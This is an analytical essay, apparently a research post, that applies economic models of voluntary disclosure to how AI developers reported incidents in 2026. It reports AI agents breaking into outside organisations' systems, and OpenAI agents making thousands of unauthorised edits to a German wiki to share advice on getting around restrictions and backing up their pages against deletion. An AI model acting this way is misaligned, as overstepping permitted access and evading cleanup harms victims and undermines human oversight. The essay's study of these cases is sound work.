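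The second version is closer to real incidents. Most companies have nothing dramatic to report in most weeks, so silence is normal and a company with a serious incident can stay quiet without attracting suspicion. There was no good reason to believe, as strict unravelling implies, that every developer still silent at the end of July 2026 had a worse record than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed failures. However, one of the silent developers, Google, did know of break-ins by its models.

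Grossman's paper suggests a partial remedy. Some qualities, such as how well a car is built, are too hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. A good seller can therefore offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a promise to pay compensation whenever an outsider discovers an intrusion that the developer hadn't reported. This promise would be cheap for a company with good monitoring and honest reporting, but expensive for one that hid incidents or failed to look for them.

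A company can also publish some incidents and leave out others. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he was shown. OpenAI said that the first six cases it published under its September framework were an incomplete selection. On Milgrom's reasoning, readers should have expected the missing cases to be at least as bad as the worst of the six, and one of the missing cases was the Medicare intrusion. But OpenAI may have picked the six for other reasons, such as to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and a company trying to flatter itself needn't have admitted leaving anything out.

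### Whether audiences are sceptical enough

In all these models, the audience is assumed to think carefully about silence. Jin and colleagues tested that assumption in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired them anonymously and showed one person in each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could either report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other person, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

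This setup is almost exactly the five-grade example, so in theory senders should report every number above 1 and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. In practice, senders reported roughly 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s.

Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers guessed too high. When people got no feedback between rounds, receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.3 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged just under 1.8. Jin and colleagues later asked participants what they thought the others had done. Senders were fairly accurate about how receivers responded to silence. Receivers knew that senders hid nearly all the 1s, but they thought senders reported only about 27% of 2s, when senders actually reported 42%, so they overestimated how many middling numbers were hidden.

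Experience on its own did little to correct this. People who switched between the two roles overestimated silent senders' numbers about as much as those who stayed in one role. Neither multiplying the stakes by ten nor showing people the overall totals of reported and unreported numbers made receivers significantly better. Telling participants the true number after every round, as some sessions did, worked. In the last 15 rounds of those sessions, their average guess after silence was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) therefore limit their conclusion to settings without repeated feedback, and to "many" receivers rather than all.

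The exact numbers don't apply to AI companies. Jin and colleagues caution against generalising the size of the effect, and their receivers knew for certain that the sender was informed, so they had less reason than the public to interpret silence charitably. But they also cite evidence from outside the laboratory that film distributors tend to keep their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences don't fully work out what the missing reviews mean.

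People who follow AI incidents get little of the feedback that helped in the experiment. They seldom find out what a silent company was hiding, and when they do, it is often months later. As a result, most of the public probably reads too little into silence. Some close observers may read too much into it after 2026, when several silent developers turned out to be hiding something. Those cases became known because there was something to find, while companies that are silent because nothing happened get no coverage. Someone who learns only from the exposed cases will overestimate how often silent companies are hiding something.

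### When audiences want different things

In the apple example, more apples are better for every buyer. But AI developers have several audiences, and news that pleases one may alarm another. Suppose tests show a model to be very good at breaking into computers. Investors may be impressed, while a regulator may want to restrict the model. If the developer says nothing, investors following the unravelling logic should conclude that the model is weak, and the regulator should conclude that it is dangerous. They can't both be right, so to interpret the silence, an observer needs some idea of whose reaction the developer cares about most.

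Silence is even harder to interpret when a company has rivals. According to Smith, much depends on whether the company's good news is also good for its competitors. News of a private advantage, such as lower costs, tends to discourage rivals, so the company has a strong reason to share it. News that the whole market is growing encourages them, so the company may keep it quiet. A developer that finds a new training method may want investors to hear about it, but not competitors, who would then know that the method is worth trying. In a 1990 model by Wagenhofer that Smith describes, companies may disclose only moderate news. They hide bad news from investors, and they hide very good news because it would provoke another party to act against them.

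A developer can partly avoid the conflict by telling its audiences separately. OpenAI, for example, reported the German wiki incident to the European Commission but not to the public.

Managers also issue forecasts of bad news more often than these models of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. The models assume that a company cares only about what people think of it today. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they don't disclose in time. Similar motives could explain why Anthropic announced in July that its AI models had broken into three organisations, and why OpenAI told Services Australia about an intrusion that might otherwise never have become known. A developer that expects the victim or a journalist to find out eventually also has a good reason to disclose first.

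## What the length of a delay reveals

In the models so far, a developer decides only once whether to disclose an incident. Real developers can also delay, so outsiders see silences of different lengths, some of which end in disclosure. How much each extra week of silence should count against a developer depends mainly on how quickly honest companies report incidents and how long dishonest ones can avoid exposure.

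### A worked example for day 60

Consider an invented example in which developers deliberately hold back 20% of the incidents they detect. They disclose the other 80% as soon as they finish the necessary work, which takes an average of 30 days from detection. They disclose the held-back incidents only when an outsider exposes them, which takes an average of 180 days. Both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so within each group the chance of disclosure on any given day doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted.

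The probability that an incident is still undisclosed after t days is then e^(−t/30) if the developer is honest and e^(−t/180) if it is delaying strategically. On day 60 these probabilities are 13.5% and 71.7%, so continued silence is 5.3 times as likely under strategic delay. This raises the probability of strategic delay from 20% (odds of 1:4) to 57% (about 1.3:1).

In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, honest developers are handling 80 and the other 20 are being held back. By day 60, about 11 of the 80 and about 14 of the 20 are not yet public, so held-back incidents make up more than half of those still undisclosed.

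If honest work takes 70 days on average, about 34 of the 80 honest cases are still unfinished on day 60. The same silence then raises the probability of strategic delay only to 30%. (Manifold's 70-day median is not an estimate of this average, since it includes the time before detection.)

Now suppose an observer hears nothing until the developer discloses the incident, and learns only that the disclosure came 60 days after detection. With the original 30-day average, the probability of strategic delay is 18%, slightly lower than before the observer knew the timing.

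The silence lasted as long as in the first case, but this observer also knows that it ended on day 60. On any given day, an honest developer that is still working has about a 1 in 30 chance of disclosing, while a strategic developer has about a 1 in 180 chance of being exposed. Disclosure on day 60 is therefore six times as likely from an honest developer that is still working, which cuts the odds of strategic delay from 1.3:1 to about 0.22:1.

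| Days since detection | Still silent, honest average 30 days | Still silent, honest average 70 days | Disclosed that day, honest average 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| 60 | 57% | 30% | 18% |
| 90 | 75% | 35% | 34% |
| 120 | 88% | 42% | 54% |
| 180 | 97% | 55% | 86% |

If honest developers take 30 days on average to disclose an incident, a disclosure before about day 65 leaves the observer less suspicious than at the start, and a later one leaves the observer more suspicious.

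The last column also assumes that the observer doesn't know what prompted the disclosure. Suppose outsiders expose incidents at the same rate whatever the developer's intentions, and the 30-day average already includes the honest developers they expose. If an outsider exposed the incident on day 60, the probability of strategic delay stays at 57%, because exposure on that day was equally likely for both kinds of developer. If the developer disclosed it unprompted, the probability falls to zero, but only because the example assumes that strategic developers never volunteer anything.

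The exponential distribution is another simplification. Some honest investigations take far longer than others, which matters most when a silence is already long. Suppose that 90% of honest cases average 10 days and the other 10% average 210. The overall average is still 30 days, but the probability of strategic delay given silence on day 180 falls from 97% to 68%. To judge a six-month silence, an observer therefore needs to know how long the slowest honest cases take, as well as the average.

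The "still silent" columns also have a practical limitation, since they apply only when the observer knows that the developer has detected the incident, and the public rarely knows this while a company is silent. A victim who received a private notice, a regulator with a confidential report, or a journalist with a source inside the company may know. Most other people have to wait for the disclosure and use the last column.

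### Why bad news comes in clusters

A strategic developer might come forward before anyone exposes it, for instance because other companies have published bad news. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) presents a model of how this can happen. In the model, a manager may privately learn something about the firm, but investors don't know whether or when the manager learned it. Related public news, such as news about the state of the industry, will arrive later. The manager wants the firm's market value to be high over the whole period and can't take back a disclosure.

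A manager with fairly good news could raise the share price by publishing it immediately. But if public news is coming and turns out to be very good, investors might value the firm even more highly without knowing its own figures, and publishing early gives up that chance. Firms therefore disclose less while waiting for public news than they would if none were coming. In a summary of the paper, Acharya adds that firms may volunteer nothing just before the public news, in an "information blackout".

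As in Jung and Kwon's model, bad public news can lead a manager to publish private bad news by pushing the rating of silent firms below what the private news would justify. Good public news gives the manager more reason to stay silent. If the private news would justify a rating of 45 and the rating of silent firms rises from 50 to 70, publishing would lower the firm's rating by 25 points instead of 5.

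Acharya and colleagues find that this clustering occurs only if firms could have disclosed before the public news arrived. In that case, the firms still silent when it arrives are those that preferred their old rating to the one they would have received by disclosing. Some of them will disclose if the news lowers their rating, but none will if it raises it.

Real markets show a similar pattern. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) notes that a shock such as the 2008 stock market crash usually leads to a flood of reports about individual firms' troubles, while good economic events don't lead to a similar flood of good company news.

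Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev describe another reason for bad news to cluster. In their account, abandoning a failing project hurts a manager's reputation, but less so when others have bad news too. Managers may therefore wait for a shock to the whole industry, when some good projects also have to end, so that they can "blend in with the crowd". In the model of Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, disclosure becomes attractive because investors think less of firms that stay silent.

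### The disclosures of July to September 2026

Four developers disclosed within 59 days that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The disclosure dates below come from the Associated Press timeline.

| Developer | Public disclosure | Days since the previous disclosure | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | – | On or around July 20 |
| Anthropic | July 30 | 9 | Probably July, in a review of old tests |
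| Meta | August 5 | 6 | Not known |
| Google | September 18 | 44 | July |

One explanation is that OpenAI's announcement made disclosure less damaging to other developers' reputations. The first developer to admit that its model had attacked an outside company could expect to be treated as uniquely careless, but Anthropic and Meta would be reporting a problem that was already known. If they already knew about their own incidents, late July was a good time to reveal them.

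The other explanation is that the Hugging Face attack prompted AI developers to search their logs. Anthropic and Meta would then have disclosed soon after OpenAI because they had only just found their incidents.

Detection dates would help distinguish these explanations. A developer that had known about an incident since May but published in the two weeks after OpenAI's announcement could have been waiting for another developer to disclose first. If it found the incident only after that announcement, it could not have been withholding it beforehand.

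The timing of Anthropic's disclosure fits a search better than concealment, because the company appears to have found its three breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It could have known about one of them earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Meta's dates don't support one explanation over the other, because its detection date is missing. Its incident involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had just described, so the two disclosures shouldn't count as independent evidence about the industry.

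Neither explanation fits Google's delay well. Google learned of its incidents in July, so a late search can't explain its silence until September. If the reputational harm from disclosing had fallen enough for Anthropic and Meta to come forward, Google should have done so in August, but it disclosed only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its news wasn't obviously worse than what its rivals had already admitted, since Google's model had broken into three companies and Anthropic's models into three organisations.

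In the model, bad industry news prompts a disclosure only if it makes people think worse of the silent firms. Google may have judged that hardly anyone suspected it, in which case silence was still better for its reputation. The delay could also have had an innocent cause, such as work with the affected companies. But Google's announcement was a forced disclosure, so it is weak evidence of when developers choose to come forward. Journalists and researchers had also begun looking for incidents after July, and their work can produce a cluster even if every developer wants to stay silent.

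Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* contains some evidence from inside the industry about what companies knew. An unnamed source says the Hugging Face incident began a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling up safely. Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the trouble had apparently lasted longer and spread further than they first believed. If he is right, many researchers hadn't known about the earlier incidents, which favours the search explanation. But Shipper doesn't work at one of the labs, and a company's security team or lawyers can already know about something that surprises its researchers.

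Even an early detection date wouldn't settle the question for a single company. With the invented 30-day average, an honest developer that was still investigating on July 21 would have a 39% chance of finishing by August 5, regardless of what OpenAI did. An observer would need either several such coincidences or internal evidence that the company had finished investigating and was waiting to disclose.

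The two explanations can both be true. A company that expects less damage to its reputation from what it finds has less reason to avoid looking, so a fall in that expected damage could have prompted some of the searches. If Anthropic first detected the breaches in late July, it wasn't hiding known breaches before then, but that wouldn't explain why nobody had reviewed the tests sooner.

### When a later disclosure looks better

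*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows that investors can rationally give a company more credit for disclosing later, even though a company that discloses early may seem to have less to hide.

Guttman and colleagues' model, detailed in their 2012 working paper, has two periods and two pieces of news, such as a firm's revenues and its costs. In the first period, the firm's manager learns each piece with the same probability. In the second, he may learn whatever he missed. He can publish either piece, both or neither in each period, but anything he publishes must be true. Investors can see which piece he has published but not when he learned it. The manager wants a high share price in both periods.

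Suppose he publishes only the revenue figure. Investors then have to guess the cost figure, which he may be hiding or may not know. The better they expect it to be, the higher the share price.

If he published the revenue figure in the first period, he may have known both figures by then and published only the better one. If he published it in the second period, it is also possible that he learned the cost figure first and withheld it. That would be bad news about costs, because he would have withheld only a poor figure. But the late disclosure also makes it less likely that he has known the cost figure all along, because he would already have published a middling one. If he doesn't know it, it is probably about average.

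Guttman and colleagues prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. To see why, suppose investors estimate the missing figure at 40 out of 100 after an early disclosure. That estimate averages over managers who don't know the figure and managers who are hiding one below 40, since anyone with a higher figure would have published it by the second period. After a late disclosure, investors can also rule out some of the hidden figures, such as those between 30 and 40 that a manager learned in the first period and would have published then. Ruling out figures below the average of 40 raises the investors' estimate.

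The late discloser therefore ends up with a share price at least as high as the early discloser's, even though both publish the same figure. But early disclosure can be worthwhile because it raises the price in the first period. Managers who care most about the near term, such as those about to issue shares or debt, disclose early more often.

This result only partly applies to AI incidents. It relies on investors not knowing when the manager learned the news. Once the papers tabled in Australia showed that OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach by August 12, the company could no longer benefit from doubt about that date. The model also assumes that good and bad news take equally long to arrive, but a serious incident usually takes longer to investigate than a trivial one.

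It helps to consider what a developer hasn't disclosed as well as how quickly it discloses. A developer that promptly reports a mild incident may be withholding a worse one, while another that reports an incident after two months may have only just learned about it and have nothing to hide. An observer who ranks developers by speed alone would rate the first as more honest.

The working paper also finds that after the manager has published one piece of news, the share price falls over time if he publishes nothing more, because investors think it increasingly likely that he has learned the other piece and finds it unfavorable. Similarly, if a developer's first notice omits the cause or the damage, observers should grow more suspicious as the weeks pass without those details. OpenAI published its first notice on Hugging Face on July 21 and its full technical report on August 26, so by this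 reasoning observers should have been more suspicious of the missing details in late August than in July.

But companies sometimes publish further news that makes them look worse, which is hard to explain if they care only about their current rating. By August 10, the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios. On October 23, Anthropic published an internal review of what appears to be part of the same episode. The Associated Press quotes its finding that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". By then, the public had known the outline for at least 74 days. Anthropic also offered some reassurance, saying that its newer models were less likely to behave this way, but it could have left out the unflattering detail.

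### Early release and longer scrutiny

In *When to Drop a Bombshell*, Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018) reach the more intuitive conclusion that the party with more to fear from scrutiny releases its information later. Their model differs in that people can't verify a disclosure immediately, but learn gradually after its release whether it holds up.

In the model, a sender is either good or bad and wants to look good on a particular date. The sender becomes able to release information at a random time, and can then release it immediately, later or never. An early release gives the audience longer to examine the information before that date. For an AI developer, the information might be a report that an escaped agent did no serious harm. The developer is good if further checking would tend to confirm the report, and bad if it is hiding damage that outsiders might find. The date could be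 a product launch, a funding round or a vote on a bill.

In equilibrium, good senders release their information as soon as they can. Bad senders sometimes do the same, but they tend to wait longer and sometimes never release anything. If both types always released as soon as they could, the timing would reveal nothing about the sender, so a bad sender would do better by waiting and avoiding scrutiny. If only good senders released early, everyone would believe an early release, and a bad sender would be tempted to copy it. In equilibrium, the extra trust a bad sender gains by releasing early just makes up for the greater risk of being caught.

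The 2017 working paper by Gratton and colleagues includes a version in which scrutiny can disprove a false claim but never prove a true one. If we apply the values from one of its illustrations to a 100-day period, senders wait 100 days on average for the chance to release, a false claim survives for 50 days on average, and the audience starts with a 50% belief that the sender is good. The paper's formula then gives the following beliefs immediately after a release:

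- 100% before about day 46
- 58% on day 60
- 43% on day 75
- 34% on day 100, the same as for a sender who never releases anything

In this example, a bad sender never makes the announcement before day 46, because the audience would have too much time to disprove the claim. By the final day, the audience trusts a sender who makes the announcement no more than one who stays silent.

An observer using this model should count the days between the disclosure and the date the developer cares about. If two companies each disclose 40 days after detection, one three months before a launch and the other the evening before, only the first gives outsiders much time to check its account. If no important date is near, the model gives little reason to treat a late disclosure as suspicious.

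Gratton and colleagues test the prediction on 15 scandals involving US presidents who were running for re-election between 1977 and 2008. They count a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed serious wrongdoing or other damaging conduct, and as fake if, for example, everyone involved was cleared. Fake scandals tended to appear closer to the election than real ones. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant over the whole presidential term (p = 0.114). It was significant for the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks before an election (p = 0.003), though ten cases is a very small sample.

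Gratton and colleagues also look at US companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 2016. Companies whose shares later did worse than the market had tended to leave less time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading. The difference was significant at the 1% level. However, the exact pattern that the model predicts fitted the data when they measured performance over five years, but their test rejected it over three years.

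"When to Drop a Bombshell" acknowledges that bad senders might also release information later because they receive it later, and its data on share sales can't rule this out. The same problem arises with AI incidents. An agent that broke into several systems and deleted its traces takes longer to investigate than one that filled in a web form, so the worst incidents would tend to come out last even if every developer were honest. To tell whether developers delay strategically, an observer would have to compare incidents that are similarly hard to investigate.

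Guttman and colleagues find that late disclosures look better, and Gratton and colleagues find that early ones do, but the two results apply to different kinds of claim. An affected agency can often use its own records to confirm quickly that a model got into its website, while a claim that the model copied nothing can take months to check. Early release therefore signals confidence mainly when a developer makes a claim that takes a long time to check, because releasing early gives others time to prove the company wrong.

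### Evidence from companies that withheld bad news

These models show that strategic delay can make sense, but not how common it is. The best evidence on its frequency comes from listed companies, whose share prices show how investors react to news.

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, look for signs of delay in how strongly share prices react to news. Suppose a company receives three pieces of good news and three of bad, each worth 1% of its share price. If the manager releases good news as it arrives but saves up the bad, investors see three rises of 1% and one fall of 3%. Kothari and colleagues find that share prices react more strongly to bad news than to good, and conclude that managers, on average, delay bad news.

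The evidence is indirect, because nobody observes managers withholding bad news. The reactions would also differ if bad news were more serious when it arrived, or if investors disliked losses more than they liked gains. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers can't see what managers know privately. It uses otherwise unexplained bets against a company's shares as a rough measure of hidden bad news, and finds that companies with more of these bets disclosed less bad news. This supports Kothari and colleagues by a different method, though it still depends on how well the bets track what managers know.

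Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, study events that are closer to AI incidents. They compare cyber-attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed one. They conclude that companies under-report cyber-attacks, and that managers tend to withhold the more damaging ones.

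The difference of 2.9 percentage points probably arose partly because the withheld attacks were worse, and part of it may reflect investors' anger at the secrecy. A manager therefore can't use the figures to estimate how much the company would have saved by disclosing a particular attack. The figures also leave out withheld attacks that nobody discovered, which may have been less serious or just better hidden.

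In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) find significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Such delays are much harder to attribute to slow investigation, since people who trade on an attack already know that it matters. Insiders did less of this trading where state law clearly required companies to report attacks, which suggests that strict rules reduce the opportunity to profit from a delay.

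Both lines of research make it reasonable to start with some suspicion that a company is delaying bad news, but their numbers are harder to apply to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no publicly traded shares, so researchers can't use daily price changes to measure how investors react. Meta and Alphabet do, but they are so large that one break-in during testing may not noticeably move their share prices.

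The companies that Amir and colleagues studied were also victims of an attack, whereas an AI developer has to admit that its own system was the attacker. The developer could be more reluctant to disclose because it faces blame and perhaps lawsuits from the victim. But some investors could react less negatively if they take the incident as a sign that the model is unusually capable. It isn't obvious whether a developer would expect to lose more or less than these companies did, so neither the 3.6% nor the 0.7% is a good estimate of its expected loss.

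Neither study can supply the 20% prior in the worked example. Kothari and colleagues find an average tendency to delay news but don't count how many pieces of news managers delayed. Amir and colleagues can count the withheld attacks that outsiders discovered, but estimating the share of attacks that companies withhold would also require knowing how many withheld attacks nobody discovered.

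## Evidence that separates strategic from logistical delay

Studies of listed companies give reason to suspect that firms hold back bad news, but they can't explain why a particular developer stayed silent for seven weeks. The other circumstances of the case often do more to explain the silence than its length does. An observer can ask who brought the incident to light, whom the company had already told, and what it was saying about related matters in the meantime. Such facts are markers, meaning they are more probable under one explanation than the other. Each marker also has an innocent reading, and it counts for less when that reading fits the case well.

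### Who prompted the disclosure, and who already knew

Disclosure forced by an outsider is some evidence of strategic delay, but only if the developer already knew about the incident when the outsider acted. A developer that is withholding an incident will often stay silent until someone exposes it, whereas one that is still investigating will usually publish unprompted, though an outsider sometimes discloses the incident first. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI did, but for about four of those days OpenAI hadn't connected the attack to its agents, so the order of the announcements is little evidence of strategy.

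Some honest companies will have more forced disclosures than others because outsiders can see more of what their agents do. Outsiders can find traces of an agent that writes on public websites, but not of one that damages only its developer's own servers. A reporter's call may also bring forward an announcement that was almost ready. The company could show this with a draft dated before the call, and would have good reason to do so.

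Promptly notifying the victim in private is evidence that a delay in public disclosure was logistical. A victim that knows about an intrusion can publish it, sue or complain to a regulator, so a developer hoping to conceal it takes a large risk by telling the victim early. This evidence is strongest when the victim hadn't noticed the intrusion, and weaker when a law or contract required the notice. It also mainly helps show whether the developer was hiding the incident from the victim. Companies whose security has failed often prefer silence themselves, so a developer can warn them within days and still expect the public not to find out.

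### Omissions, denials and changing reasons

A company that publishes a report, a list of cases or a reply to a legislator can easily mention a related incident. It is more likely to leave the incident out if it is delaying strategically, but how much more likely depends on the subject of the statement. A report on one attack needn't mention another. The omission is stronger evidence in a general list, as when OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of its six cases of September 16, and strongest in a reply to a direct question that covers the incident. The innocent explanation is that the people who wrote the statement didn't know about the incident or hadn't confirmed the facts.

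If a company denies an incident and the denial turns out to be false, slow investigation can't be the whole explanation, because a company that doesn't know yet can say so. The spokesperson may still have repeated in good faith what colleagues said. More often, a denial is accurate but narrow. An observer can compare it with the accusation to see which parts the company didn't deny. A company that could truthfully deny everything usually would, so a narrow denial is evidence that the rest is true, though only slight evidence because lawyers like short statements.

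A changing explanation for a delay is suspicious because the real reason stays the same, while an invented one may need replacing when the facts contradict it. But a delay can have several causes, and the security team may know one while the press office knows another, so a company can add detail without changing its story. A new explanation counts as evidence of strategic delay when it is incompatible with the old one, or when the company dropped the old one after someone disproved it.

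### Pressure on staff

When employees report that managers told them to keep quiet, they are describing the decision itself, so their accounts can be stronger evidence than anything inferred from dates. But companies commonly restrict who may talk about a breach, so an instruction not to speak to journalists is almost as likely at an honest company as at a secretive one.

An instruction not to warn the victim, or not to look for similar incidents, is much harder to explain as caution. An observer needs to know what managers prohibited, but anonymous accounts are often vague about this. Unnamed sources may also have a grievance or have heard about the order from one another.

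### Launch dates and the speed of good news

Large AI developers have so many important dates that a late disclosure just after a product launch, a funding round or a hearing is only weak evidence of strategic delay. Critics often notice such timing, and a company that wanted to protect the event would wait until it was over. But most disclosures will fall near an important date whatever the reason for the delay. Suppose a company has ten such dates in a year, and an observer counts any disclosure within two weeks of one, before or after, as suspicious. If these periods don't overlap, they cover 290 days, or 79% of the year. Even if every strategic disclosure fell within them, the likelihood ratio would be less than 1.3.

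Events in September 2026 show how easily such coincidences arise. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) demanded answers by September 15, and OpenAI published its disclosure framework the next day. Senator Josh Hawley then asked for documents by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Almost any publication date that month would have been close to some outside event. Timing is stronger evidence of strategic delay when the company controlled the date, had finished its investigation well before, and published within a day or two of the event.

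Another test is whether a company publishes good news faster than bad. If it announces flattering results within days of getting them and embarrassing ones after months, a general staff shortage can't explain the difference. Incidents do take more work than achievements, because the company has to contact victims and sometimes repair flaws, so a fair comparison would use findings of similar difficulty. It would also need the date of each finding, which companies rarely give for good news. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign it had stopped was fairly flattering but still took about two months.

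### OpenAI's breach of 2023

An older case at OpenAI is an early example of how the company decided what to publish, though it involved a human hacker and wasn't an AI incident. In early 2023 the hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024, in Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

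Investigation can't explain the more than 14 months between the staff meeting and the article, because the executives had already decided against an announcement. According to Metz's sources, they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. These reasons concern harm rather than how people would react, but they leave out the interest of governments, which were already worried about the theft of AI secrets.

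OpenAI told its whole staff about the breach, which made it harder to keep secret and so counts somewhat against concealment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher there, later said that the company had dismissed him after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI said that those concerns hadn't led to his departure. Because the accounts conflict, his dismissal is poor evidence that OpenAI pressured staff to hide the breach.

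An observer judging OpenAI in 2026 should start with a higher prior for concealment because the company knowingly kept the 2023 breach from the public until a newspaper reported it. The observer shouldn't then count that breach again as a marker in a later case.

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents began to write on DSEwiki, a German-language site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had given the agents timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around restrictions.

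Willison (2026) gives the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on May 11 and started posting on DSEwiki on May 24. A moderator noticed on June 2 and began cleaning up. From June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they created backup copies when they saw that someone was deleting their pages. The editing stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. SiliconANGLE counts a total of about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and about 1,000 on other sites.

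The public learned of this from four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who began looking for stray AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They found the wiki in late August and published their report on September 4. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's servers, but OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that it was responsible.

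The researchers have better evidence that OpenAI already knew. Visitors using OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared on the site on June 21, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped editing it the next day. An employee could have come across the site by chance, but that wouldn't explain why the editing stopped. Somebody at OpenAI had probably found the activity and stopped most of it by June 22, 75 days before the company acknowledged it. The visits don't show that this person told anyone senior.

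The evidence about what OpenAI's leadership knew comes from Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan's summary, the story also includes employees' claims that executives had pressured them to stay silent. In the passages Willison quotes, four people instead describe resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers, to investigators who wanted to look more widely.

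These are separate accusations. Resisting a wider investigation would be the worse of the two, though a manager could honestly have wanted a small team to finish with Hugging Face first.

"Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," an OpenAI spokesperson said in the company's first reply, as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. This narrow denial leaves open whether officials knew and whether executives, rather than lawyers, asked staff to keep quiet, but nobody has shown it to be false. The company also said that it couldn't respond properly to a report it hadn't seen, since Reuters and the researchers had refused it a copy. Yet it disputed, based on its own analysis, an expert's description of the activity as hacking, and it said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. These last two statements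 suggest that OpenAI had examined the matter before the story appeared.

On September 5, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a research matter, as it did other cases of misalignment. Reuters asked what the company had known and why it had waited but got no immediate answer, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026).

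Some evidence supports the research explanation. OpenAI had already published unflattering findings about its internal coding agents and, in its safety notes for the model GPT-5.6, about similar behaviour. A company determined to hide misalignment wouldn't have done that. OpenAI's reason also changed little over time. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports the company's later explanation that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before, which fits what it said on September 5.

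A research classification can explain why OpenAI issued no press release, but not why it didn't notify the moderator of the wiki, which belonged to someone else. He was deleting thousands of pages by hand, and a short email in June would have helped him. OpenAI could strengthen its case by producing a research draft on the wiki from before September 4, but it hasn't publicly done so.

The unanswered question from members of Congress is even harder to reconcile with logistical delay. Twenty-nine members wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack on August 10, in a letter published by Casar's congressional office (2026). They asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary in training, testing or ordinary use, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked about other incidents that had affected companies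 "in similar ways".

OpenAI might reasonably have thought that a defaced hobby site didn't resemble the attack on Hugging Face. Omitting the incident is harder to justify in response to the question about boundaries, because the researchers say the agents had permission to read the web but not to write on it, and wrote on it thousands of times. OpenAI replied on August 31 without giving a number. A footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and Casar complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count them.

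Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the reply a cover-up, which is a little stronger than what the documents prove. The footnote shows that somebody at OpenAI knew of relevant events in those months, but it may refer to other misbehaviour from May that OpenAI had already described in its Black Hat talk. The company was also in the middle of a search that would have made any total out of date. Still, it could have told Congress, without further investigation, that there were more cases and that it was counting them.

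Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI left the wiki out of its August 26 technical report and outside the scope of the independent review. These omissions are weaker evidence because the report was about a different attack, and Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits in the review, discloses that earlier training incidents were out of scope. Any review of a single event needs limits, but these limits gave the reviewers little chance of finding the wiki.

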